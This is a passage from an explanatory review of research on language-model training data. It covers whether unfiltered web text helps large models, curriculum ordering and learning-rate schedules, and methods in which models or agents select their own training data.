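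A sample 15 times as large took about 150 times as much computing. A model with 80 million parameters overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but not on the largest, where its loss would have started to rise before it caught up. Larger models needed fewer epochs. A larger pool therefore requires a larger model as well as more training.

### Shuffled words and random strings

In a further test, Mohri and colleagues added junk to the smallest sample, either strings of made-up words drawn at random from a list of 10,000 or new web documents with all their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the smallest model, and the damage shrank as the models grew. With the random strings, the larger models came close to the loss they reached without them.

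After about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled documents than without them, even when there were several times as many shuffled documents as normal ones. Only the most extreme mixture, with eight times as many, had not caught up when the runs ended. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" and "France" close together, so a model can learn that the words are related. But by 11 billion tokens, the model trained without shuffled documents had been through its text about 16 times, so the result may mainly show that training on new shuffled text is better than repeating the same normal text again.

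The shuffled documents did some harm at the start of a text. Nothing before the first word indicates whether a document is shuffled, so the model's prediction of that word has to allow for both cases. When the researchers measured the loss on the first token alone, the advantage disappeared.

### The projection to 240 trillion tokens

Mohri and colleagues estimated how much computing it would take for the whole 240-trillion-token pool to beat RefinedWeb. The usual approximation for training compute is

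$$C = 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

They assumed a fixed ratio of 600 training tokens per parameter. For each model size, they used their experiments to estimate the pool size at which that much training would be just enough for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. Compute plotted against pool size on logarithmic scales was nearly a straight line, which they extended to a pool of 240 trillion tokens. They repeated this with four epochs of training instead of the fixed ratio. Both lines gave about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

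The two assumptions describe very different models, as one can see by solving the formula for exactly 10³⁰:

| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |
| Four epochs | 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

Even the smaller of these has about thirty times as many parameters as Marin's largest model. Its 42 epochs are also far more than the number at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, which is between 12 and 13 by Chai and Xiong's formula. Applying that formula here requires extrapolating beyond their data.

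Mohri and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, so the threshold is 2,000 times higher. They cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. If compute kept growing at that rate, it would reach 10³⁰ around 2032. By their estimate, developers who train on the whole web should keep filtering until then.

The direction of this result is much more credible than the figure of 10³⁰ FLOPs, which is a very long extrapolation. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the study's largest sample, and 10³⁰ FLOPs is more than a billion times the compute at the last crossing point in the table above. The lines fit closely, but each has at most five points, one per model size, and some of the crossing points were extrapolated from runs that had stopped too early. The compute threshold rises as a power of the pool size, so an error of only 0.25 in the exponent would change the final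 figure about twelvefold.

### Why a large model might tolerate bad text

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle good and bad text with separate parts of itself, while a small model has to make them share. They prove a version of this for a very simple model, which multiplies its input by a matrix of limited rank. The rank *r* is the number of separate input-output patterns the model can store. The data come from several tasks, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap. The lowest possible error is then

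$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

The data contains *ρ* patterns, sorted from strongest to weakest, and σⱼ² is how much error the model avoids by learning pattern *j*. A pattern is strong if it is common or has a large effect on the output. The model learns the *r* strongest patterns and incurs an error of σⱼ² for each of the others.

Suppose there are two useful patterns with strengths 9 and 1, and a spam pattern with strength 4. A model with room for two patterns learns the stronger useful one and the spam, and misses the weaker useful one. Filtering out the spam lets it learn both useful patterns. A model with room for three learns all of them, so filtering no longer helps it learn the useful ones.

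This is a plausible explanation of why small models need filters, but it leaves out much of what the experiments measured. It assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't cover repetition, and it shows only that junk becomes harmless, whereas the discarded web text was useful. It also assumes that junk and good inputs never overlap, which is reasonable for random strings because they are easy to tell from English, but a confident false statement may look exactly like a true one.

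That is where Mohri and colleagues expect harm. A model that often sees the wrong capital for France in ordinary-looking sentences will learn the wrong capital, however large it is. They describe this with a second simple model, which answers a question by a vote among similar training examples. If a share *P* of the votes is correct, a filter lowers the loss by

$$-\ln\left(P + (1-P)\,\frac{\text{share of wrong examples kept}}{\text{share of right examples kept}}\right)$$

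A filter that keeps 80 percent of the right examples and 20 percent of the wrong ones lowers the loss by 0.47 if half of the examples are right before filtering, but by only 0.05 if 94 percent are. A filter that keeps 2 percent of the right examples and 4 percent of the wrong ones makes the model's answers worse. This could happen by chance with a rare fact, because a strict filter may delete nearly every page that mentions it.

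To see how common false statements are, the researchers searched the web pool for documents about questions from four subjects in MMLU, the exam benchmark, and had a language model judge them. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The ratios in biology and genetics were similar, and in world religions no document contradicted the answer. But the researchers picked subjects with rare keywords, and people probably write more falsehoods about other subjects. The ratio could easily be worse for medical myths or political rumours.

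### How far the result carries

No other group appears to have published a replication of the study or a detailed reply to it. The result agrees with the reversal in image-text models and with Chai and Xiong's measurements on repetition, but several features of the study's design could have favoured the unfiltered text.

Mohri and colleagues used a batch size of about 524,000 tokens in every run, meaning that the model processed that much text before each change to its weights. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), training on repeated data works better with smaller batches than usual. The strictest filter left so little text that one pass through it took only 27 batches. With a batch size chosen for each dataset, the filtered text might have kept helping for longer.

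The range of alternatives was also narrow. The projection concerns only RefinedWeb, which removes 87 percent of the text, and a much milder filter could be harder to beat. The English filter alone removes 72 percent, much of it presumably good writing in other languages. The unfiltered pool may have beaten that filter more because text in other languages is useful than because junk is.

A developer can also keep every document and sample the better ones more often, as Marin's team did with its quality bands. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) found that such a mix beat both the full pool and the selected examples alone for image-text models. Mohri and colleagues did not weight documents this way, so their experiments are stronger evidence for keeping low-quality text in the pool than for giving it its natural share.

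All their models were dense, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. Marin's largest model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, and it is unclear whether that share or the total would count as capacity. The study also covered only pretraining, so it can't show whether a model trained on unfiltered text would be as easy to turn into a useful assistant as one trained on filtered text.

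Loss may also understate the value of a strict filter, which can raise test scores without lowering the loss. Mohri and colleagues checked three easy question-answering benchmarks and found roughly the same pattern, though the results were noisy. Their models were too small for harder exams, where a filter's advantage might last longer.

The pool dates from before 2023 and contains little AI-written text. Newer crawls contain more, and nobody knows yet whether it would be as harmless to a large model as shuffled words. Near-copies also make up a far larger share of the full pool than of a small sample. Fang and colleagues found that 33 percent of DCLM-Baseline consisted of near-copies when they built it from a small part of the web, and 83 percent when they started from twenty times as much. One pass through 240 trillion tokens would therefore already include a lot of repetition.

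Finally, reaching the lowest loss a dataset can give may take impractically long. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion distinct tokens, could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best stopping point.

### How much human text there is

The choice between repeating good text and admitting worse text becomes urgent only when developers run short of good text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; updated 2024) estimated the supply of public human-written text. No newer estimate of the same kind seems to have replaced it.

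| Source | Tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

They estimated the number of text tokens on the indexed web by multiplying about 250 billion pages in Google's index by 7,000 bytes of text per page, then dividing by about four bytes per token. They roughly estimated that all the images on the web are equivalent to another 300 trillion tokens, and all the video to 1,350 trillion.

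To estimate how much of the raw text is usable, Villalobos and colleagues assumed, based on earlier filtering experiments, that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of web text without a significant loss of performance. They also assumed that repetition could stretch the remainder by up to five times, which gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, so they expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. New writing won't delay this by much, because the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, as *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out.

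The first adjustment assumes that most of the web isn't worth training on, which Mohri and colleagues dispute. If large models can use all of it, the stock is between 2.5 and 10 times larger. At 2.4-fold growth a year, that would postpone the shortage by only one to two and a half years. The extra text might also become useful too late. Villalobos and colleagues expected models to exhaust the stock at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, a twentieth of the compute at which the whole pool is projected to overtake RefinedWeb. If both projections are right, developers will run out of good new text while their models are still too small to benefit from the rest.

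## Experiments on the order of training data

A developer short of good text may get more from it by changing when the model trains on it. The default is to shuffle the documents, so the mix stays about the same throughout training. The best-known alternative starts with easy material. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. It failed when he mixed simple and complex sentences from the start, and succeeded when he began with the simple ones. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the approach its usual name, curriculum learning, in a 2009 paper that reported gains on small vision and language tasks.

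In 2021, Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur tried thousands of orderings on standard image datasets and found that random order did about as well as any. Starting with easy examples helped mainly when training time was short or many labels were wrong. Later studies of language models have found small or inconsistent gains from starting with easy material, and clearer effects from the choice of data used at the end of training.

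### Scoring difficulty and setting a schedule

A curriculum needs a difficulty score for each example. Common scores are the length of a text, the rarity of its words and the loss of an already trained model. They can disagree completely, as these plausible rankings show (1 is easiest):

| Sentence | Length | Rarest word | Model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gneiss overlies schist. | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The dog sat down. | 2 | 3 | 2 |
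| The man the dog bit ran. | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| To be or not to be, that is the question. | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The line from *Hamlet* is the longest sentence, but a model that has read it many times predicts it almost perfectly.

The developer also needs a schedule. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, in *Beyond Random Sampling*, compared three kinds of schedule in a study of more than 200 models. For eight documents numbered from easiest to hardest, the three could look like this:

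| Schedule | Order of training |
|---|---|
| Sorted | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Paced | random draws from 1–2, then from 1–4, then from 1–8 |
| Interleaved | 1, 3, 5, 7, then 2, 4, 6, 8 |

A strictly sorted schedule never returns to easy material, so the model may forget it. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026) describes a remedy in which each stage supplies 5 percent of the data in every later stage. There are six stages, with sentences of three to eight words, so the third stage is 90 percent new material and the sixth is 75 percent.

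### Pythia models in four orders

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested the effect of order over unusually long training runs. They trained models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They cut the text into samples of 2,048 tokens and scored each sample by the age at which people typically learn its words, how common its words are, or how many different verbs it contains. One run used random order, and the others went from the lowest score to the highest. Every run used the same samples. Because of limited resources, they trained the largest model only in the random and verb orders.

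To see whether data order changed the course of learning, Elgaar and Amiri took 14 measurements of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints into five phases. The smallest Pythia model went through the same sequence of phases with all four orders, and the main difference was how long it spent in each phase.

Order had more effect on training stability. In models with up to 70 million parameters, random order tended to give noisier gradients, meaning that the weight changes computed from different batches varied more. In models with up to 160 million, the output layer deteriorated late in training under random order, and the loss began to rise. The curricula largely avoided this. The differences almost vanished at 410 million parameters and were also small at a billion.

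Small size may not be the only cause. With 300 billion tokens, the smallest model trained on over 21,000 tokens per parameter, about a thousand times the Chinchilla ratio, while the billion-parameter model trained on 300 tokens per parameter. The curricula may therefore have protected models that were training far beyond the point where developers would normally stop.

The curricula had mixed effects on grammar. The verb curriculum raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the 410-million-parameter model. The word-frequency curriculum lowered accuracy on phrases like "at most three" by about 14 points. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb order in a small model, most of the accuracy advantage disappeared.

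Sorting by these scores also sorted the text by source. The frequency curriculum put much of the computer code first, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. It started with the samples that had the rarest words, but these were usually easier for a model to predict, presumably because code follows strict rules. At the other extreme, some of the highest-scoring samples were lists of keywords or verbs. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source. A developer could try to separate them by sorting within each source and keeping the mixture of sources constant throughout training.

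### Easy or hard problems first

Mathematics problems seem better suited to a curriculum, since some build on others. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,000 problems in different orders. When they measured difficulty by the number of reasoning steps, they got these scores on the GSM8K school problems and on MATH, which is much harder:

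| Model | Test | Random order | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | GSM8K | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| | MATH | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | GSM8K | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| | MATH | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | GSM8K | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| | MATH | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |

Starting with the hard problems gave the best GSM8K score for all three models, and the gain for Llama was large. But each test had only 512 problems, so each score has a standard error of about two points, and many of the other differences could be due to chance. Which order did better also depended on how the researchers defined difficulty. When they used the model's own perplexity on whole answers, easy-first order did better in 11 of 15 comparisons. Jia and colleagues give conflicting summaries of the pattern. They associate harder tasks with hard-first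 order in their introduction, but they say in their discussion of problem difficulty that easy-first order does better on harder tests.

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer an explanation for such inconsistent results. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Sudoku puzzles, synthetic mathematics problems and programming tasks. They compared an easy-to-hard curriculum, random order, and a mix in which half of each curriculum stage came from random difficulty levels:

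| Task | Curriculum | Mix | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

By the end of a curriculum, the model is training only on hard problems. Whether it stays good at easy ones depends on whether both kinds require similar changes to the weights. Ding and Ye measure this with the gradients, which describe how the loss on each kind of problem changes with each weight:

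$$\text{transfer to easy problems} = \frac{g_\text{easy} \cdot g_\text{hard}}{g_\text{easy} \cdot g_\text{easy}}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients are (2, 0) for easy problems and (1, 3) for hard ones. The transfer is 2/4, so a small training step on hard problems lowers the loss on easy problems half as much as a step on easy problems would. A negative value would mean that training on hard problems makes the model worse at easy ones.

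Transfer from hard to easy problems was strong for Sudoku and much weaker for the other two tasks, which explains why the model could safely stop practising easy Sudoku puzzles but needed to keep practising easy problems in the other tasks. Ding and Ye then adjusted the mixture during training, adding more problems from earlier levels that weren't benefiting from the current one. The scores rose to 23.1, 42.8 and 61.9 percent, higher than with any fixed schedule. This result supports their explanation better than the original comparison did, although a method with several adjustable settings has more chances to fit three benchmarks.

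Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a lot, so showing it easy material first probably helps less. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) compared easy-to-hard order with reversed and constant mixtures of the same material, using three pretrained models and three training budgets. Easy-to-hard order did not produce the highest score on the hard questions in any of the nine combinations.

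### Saving the best data for last

In pretraining, developers often order data by quality instead of difficulty. They start with a broad mixture and switch to their best data near the end, as in the midtraining stage of Olmo 3. The argument is that later training partly overwrites what the model learned earlier, so the finished model retains recent data best.

Developers usually also lower the learning rate towards the end, and this works against them. The learning rate sets how far each batch moves the weights:

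$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

Here θₜ is the weights at step *t*, *g*ₜ is the gradient and ηₜ is the learning rate. Large steps make fast progress, but they keep the weights jumping about because each batch's gradient points in a slightly different direction. Small steps at the end let the weights settle. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a standard schedule in which the rate falls from 0.003 to 0.00001. With the same gradient, a document at the end of that schedule moves the weights only one three-hundredth as far as it would have at the peak rate.

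Researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality as scored by DCLM's classifier. With a constant learning rate, sorting clearly lowered the loss on held-out text. The advantage was smaller in runs where the learning rate fell further or for longer, and eventually became negligible. The held-out text was high-quality, which favours sorting because the sorted models had just trained on similar text.

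Averaging the weights of the last few checkpoints is another way to smooth out the noise, and it doesn't require smaller steps. Average scores on eight benchmarks were:

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Sorted by rising quality |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout training | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then falls | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, last six checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The best sorted run beat the best shuffled one by only 0.39 points. Li and colleagues found more variation than that between identical runs of models of similar size. The gain was larger when good data were scarce. In a test that added a small high-quality dataset after ordinary web text, sorting and averaging raised the score from 47.49 to 48.69. Sorting only the high-quality data gave no improvement, so the order of the ordinary text seems to have mattered too. Luo and colleagues got their best results by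 combining averaging with a learning rate that fell only to about a third of its peak.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, looked for the best point in training to place particular data. After training a model, they measured its loss on every batch it had trained on and plotted the losses as a curve, in the original order. The finished model had retained the most from the points where this loss was low. They then trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, placing a code-rich block of 5 billion tokens in one of ten positions. The model did best on code when the block was at the low point of the curve. When the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70 percent of training, the best position was before the drop.

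The best position may be slightly before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that when the learning rate falls steadily to zero, the finished model best fits the batches that came shortly before the final ones. Bergsma and colleagues tested this on a model with 3.9 billion parameters that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. They trained it on another 18 billion, including 1.3 billion with extra mathematics. Placing the mathematics halfway through this further training worked better than placing it at the end at all three learning rates they tried, though the effect was small. At the highest rate, the model ended up worse than before the further training, even with the mathematics placed halfway through.

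Their method may also explain a result from Meta. Finishing on training problems from GSM8K and MATH had greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 but not the 405-billion version. The larger model's final stage covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million. That is only about three updates, and the learning rate was already close to zero, so the model could hardly have learned much from the problems. As a stronger model, it may also have had less to gain.

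*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested how data order and learning rate interact in over 250 training runs. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, some of them mathematics. The total amount of mathematics stayed fixed within each comparison, but its placement varied. For example, mathematics amounting to a tenth of the extra tokens could fill the last tenth completely or make up half of the last fifth.

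When the learning rate fell throughout the extra training, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. At a constant rate, the reverse was true. The lowest losses came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics entered and lowering it only near the end. With a fixed share of mathematics, the best decay covered the last 40 percent of the mathematics stage. If the last 2.1 billion tokens were all mathematics, the learning rate would start falling with about 840 million tokens left. Across 19 sets of runs, including some with a different type of model, the best figure was always between 10 and 40 percent. The preferred figures also held when the researchers replaced the mathematics with code.

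These results help explain the disagreement about late data, because studies with different learning-rate schedules should reach different answers. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a small independent example. Adding curated data in the last 10 percent of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling throughout.

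In the experiments that varied the share of mathematics in the final stage, a higher share usually led to a higher loss on ordinary web text. A developer who wants a general system might therefore keep some of the original mixture in the final stage and accept a slightly worse result on mathematics.

### A child's video in its natural order

Children can't shuffle their experiences or replay a whole year hundreds of times. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues' word-learning model did both with the video from child S, so its success didn't show that a network could learn from the video as the child had lived it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, therefore presented S's recordings in chronological order. They used the familiar test in which the model picks the right frame out of four:

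| Training | Accuracy (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Shuffled, 400 epochs | 57.3% |
| In order, with very little review | 27.5% |
| In order, with more review | 36.4% |
| In order, with their new method (BabyCL) | 43.4% |

BabyCL divides the video into events of about three minutes and learns to distinguish frames from different events. It also learns from frames without speech and stores earlier material to review. The version in the third row, which had more review, did about as much training as BabyCL, so BabyCL's extra accuracy came from how it used the video.

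The memory was large, though, with room for recent material equal to 10 percent of the video and a sample of older material equal to another 50 percent. When Jiang and colleagues reduced these shares to 2 and 10 percent for video frames, BabyCL's best score fell from 45.0 to 38.5 percent, about one percentage point above the simpler method.

Natural order therefore hurt this model more than it helped, though the comparison exaggerates the effect because the shuffled model also repeated the data far more often. A fair test of order would give both models the same number of repeats. Natural order doesn't always hurt this much, either. Aw and colleagues' Zero-shot World Model lost little on most tasks by training on one child's video in order. According to Jiang and colleagues, Saber Sheybani and colleagues found in 2023 that the order of infants' experience was a useful curriculum for learning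 to see. Natural order may do more harm when a model learns to match words with objects, because a child can go for weeks without hearing a particular word.

A system that has to learn from events as they happen, as people do, can't shuffle its data the way a developer can shuffle stored recordings, so it will need some way of reviewing the past.

### Where order is worth the trouble

The case for training on easy problems first is stronger in reinforcement learning than in prediction, because a model rewarded only for correct answers learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Eight attempts produce at least one success about 8 percent of the time if the model has a 1 percent chance of solving the problem on each attempt, and 94 percent of the time if it has a 30 percent chance. Problems the model always solves don't help either, because they provide no failed attempts to compare with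 the successful ones, so the right difficulty changes as the model improves.

This argument concerns which problems a model can learn from at a given moment, not whether any fixed sequence is best. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) tested a different kind of schedule, gradually reducing the number of tokens a model could use for its reasoning. All the schedules had the same starting and final limits. The slowest reduction did as well as or slightly better than the others on easy problems, but it scored only 9.8 percent on a harder set. A badly timed schedule can evidently hurt performance a lot, even when the data stay the same.

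The orderings that BabyLM entrants devised in advance brought no consistent gains, so a small pretraining dataset alone doesn't justify a curriculum. A shortage of good data is a better reason to plan the order, because the developer then has to decide when in training to use it. The tests of late placement compared positions in models with up to 3.9 billion parameters, and the best position depended on the learning rate every time. A developer of a much larger system would have to choose the position and learning rate together, and could try several combinations with little compute by restarting from a checkpoint saved shortly before the final stage.

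## Experiments in which a model selects its own training data from a pool

How useful a training example is depends on what the model has already learned, and the model itself is the best source of information about that. Researchers have therefore given models a growing role in selecting their training data. In the simplest experiments, a model only supplies its loss on each document. In the most ambitious, language models write, test and revise the selection program. Selection is worthwhile only if it saves computing time or produces a better model than a random sample would.

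### The loss that training can remove

A model could train on whatever it predicts worst, but then it would keep choosing random characters, which never become easier to predict. A better rule estimates how far the loss can still fall. It takes this estimate from a reference model, which has already trained on data the developer considers relevant:

$$\text{reducible loss} = L_\text{current} - L_\text{reference}$$

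Three invented documents show the difference:

| Document | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A text the model already knows | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A new text that it could learn | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A rule based on the current loss alone would put the random characters first. The reducible-loss rule puts the new text first, but only until the model has learned it. If the model's loss on that text falls to 2.2, the text's score drops to 0.2 and other documents rank above it. This produces a curriculum without anyone planning the order. The shift away from learned text resembles the way infants stop looking at a sequence that no longer teaches them much.

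Sören Mindermann and colleagues introduced the rule in 2022 as RHO-LOSS and tested it mainly on image classifiers. In 2024, Rho-1 applied it to single tokens in language-model training, so a model could read a whole page but learn only from the highest-scoring tokens. JEST, a Google DeepMind method from the same year, scored whole batches of images and captions, because a model that learns by comparing examples learns more from some combinations than others. In each case, researchers chose the data used to train the reference model. A reference model trained on textbooks has a low loss on textbook prose, so the rule will tend to select it.

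### Learning a document's value from its effect

DataRater, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, doesn't need a reference model. A small network called the rater reads each document and gives it a weight. Another model trains for several steps on documents weighted in this way, and the researchers measure its loss on held-out text. They then calculate how a change in each weight would have changed that loss. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the answer is

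$$\frac{\partial L_\text{held-out}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\; g_\text{held-out} \cdot g_i$$

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of document *i*, η the learning rate and *g* the gradient on the document or the held-out text. Suppose the held-out gradient is (2, 1). A document with the gradient (2, 0) gives a product of 4, so a higher weight would have lowered the held-out loss. A document with the gradient (−1, 0) gives −2, so a higher weight would have raised it.

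The rater learns from these results to give higher weights to documents of the first kind. DataRater tracks the effect over several training steps, which takes much more computation. Once trained, the rater can score new documents, and the developer can discard the lowest-scoring ones. It then works much like the FineWeb-Edu classifier, except that it learned from held-out loss instead of a language model's ratings of educational value.

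### A new choice at every step

A trained rater gives a document the same score at the beginning and end of training. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, described a method that scores candidates again at every step, using the current state of the model. It works as follows:

1. Before training, a text encoder compares the documents in the pool with validation questions from a set of benchmarks. The most similar documents, 30 million tokens in all, form a proxy set.
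2. At each step, the system reads a group of candidate documents and a few documents from the proxy set.
3. It estimates how training on each candidate would change the weights, and whether that change would lower the loss on the proxy documents.
4. It draws some of the candidates, with higher scores getting a higher chance, and trains the model on them.

The score of a candidate *z* is

$$U_z = \eta\; u_z \cdot g_\text{proxy} - \eta^2\; u_z \cdot G$$

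Here *u*_z is the candidate's gradient after the optimizer has rescaled it. The optimizer turns gradients into weight changes, and common optimizers take larger steps for some weights than for others. Earlier methods used the raw gradient, so their predictions of how the weights would change could be wrong. *G* is the sum of the updates from candidates already in the batch, so the second term penalises repetition.

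With a learning rate of 1 and a proxy gradient of (2, 1), three candidates would score like this:

| Candidate | Update | Score at first | Score after A is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | already in the batch |
| B, a near-copy of A | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| C | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, an older design with 1.5 billion parameters, on 30 billion tokens from FineWeb. With one of their two optimizers, their selection method gave an average accuracy of 41.75 percent on ten benchmarks, compared with 40.29 for random selection. In another test, their method chose from pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had graded 3, while the rival methods used pages graded 4 or 5. The model trained on the lower-graded pages still had the highest average, 44.99. When they continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on scientific text, 0.5 billion selected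 tokens worked better than the full 3 billion.

These results suggest that a fixed quality grade doesn't fully capture what a model needs at a given moment. But the proxy questions came from the same ten benchmarks used in the average, so the selector was choosing text to help with those benchmarks, while the other methods mostly weren't. Wang and colleagues also included six benchmarks that had no part in the proxy. These are a better test of general improvement, but the averages above don't include them.

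### Agents that write selection rules

OPUS chooses documents by a formula that people wrote. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, let an agent, a language model that can run programs and respond to the results, write the rule itself. Their pool was ClimbMix, 400 billion tokens of web text that NVIDIA had already filtered and mixed. The agent worked in a loop:

1. It read a summary of earlier rules and their scores, and wrote a new selection program.
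2. The program picked 14.4 million of the pool's 553 million documents.
3. Four copies of a model with 125 million parameters trained on a sample of the selected documents, each with a different random seed.
4. The agent received their average score and revised the rule.

The agent could use each document's length, repetitiveness, topic, format and perplexity. Three language models each ran 200 rounds of this loop with loss as the score and another 200 with CORE, an average over 22 tests. They wrote 1,200 rules in total.

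The rule that gave the lowest loss fills a third of the training set at random. It sorts further candidates into groups of three and keeps the one with the highest score in each group, after adding random noise to the scores. The score favours varied wording, medium length and text that a small language model finds easy to predict. Easy text could be repetitive, so the rule multiplies the predictability score by (*d* + 1)/2, where *d* measures variety on a scale from −1 to 1. This lowers the predictability score of a cookie notice with a variety score of −0.8 from 0.9 to 0.09, while an article with a variety score of 0.6 drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

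Meng and colleagues then used the best rules to train larger models. This table shows their loss on held-out text from ClimbMix, in bits per byte:

| Parameters | Random | DCLM classifier | RegMix | AutoData, tuned for loss | AutoData, tuned for CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9954 | 0.9550 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8886 | 0.8529 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
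| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.8202 | 0.7848 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7766 | 0.7401 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7499 | 0.7124 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

AutoData and random selection both clearly beat the DCLM classifier and RegMix, a human-designed method that fits a regression to small training runs, as Marin's team did. Compared with random selection, the better AutoData rule lowered the loss by at most about 0.2 percent, and this advantage was gone at 1.3 billion parameters. The rule tuned for CORE scored 0.273 on that measure at the largest size, against 0.261 for random selection, but none of the gains on CORE was statistically significant.

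The loss test puts human-designed filters at a disadvantage. The held-out text came from the same pool, so a random sample matches it, while a filter that shifts the balance of the training set is likely to raise the loss. NVIDIA had also already removed much of the bad text from the pool. An agent might gain more from selecting data from a raw web pool, where random selection would be easier to beat.

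### Agents that choose post-training data

Post-training sets are small enough for an agent to try several in a day. The simplest of these systems, DataMaster, chooses only once. In *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user describes what the model should learn, and four agents narrow down a pool of examples to match. The first picks relevant subjects, the second writes filters for properties such as length and language, the third scores how much the model could learn from each example, and the fourth writes a grading scheme and applies it. The third agent may give more weight to examples the model predicts badly when the subject is medical knowledge, and rely more on other measures when it is mathematics.

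DataMaster's agents run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and choose 10,000 training examples for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and pool, covering mathematics, medicine and code. The selected examples beat all the fixed selection methods in 16 cases and the whole pool in 12. On one mathematics pool, a Qwen model averaged 34.3 percent with the selected examples, 33.1 with the whole pool and 27.7 with a random 10,000. But Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, sometimes did better than DataMaster. On the same pool, a Llama model scored 22.4 percent with Claude Code's selection and 21.2 with DataMaster's.

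In *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on a given benchmark. The agent gets test results and can try again. AutoTrainess supplies it with written procedures and tools for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the average score over seven benchmarks was 26.94, compared with 23.21 for the same agent with only a command line. The models averaged 7.53 before the agent trained them, and their developers' post-trained versions averaged 51.14.

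Only part of that gain came from the data. On one of the four models, removing the data tools lowered the score from 32.6 to 29.1, while removing the training tools lowered it to 20.2. The agents wrote new examples as well as selecting existing ones, so the scores don't isolate the effect of selection. With all its tools, the system kept only seven improvements from 111 cycles of training and evaluation.

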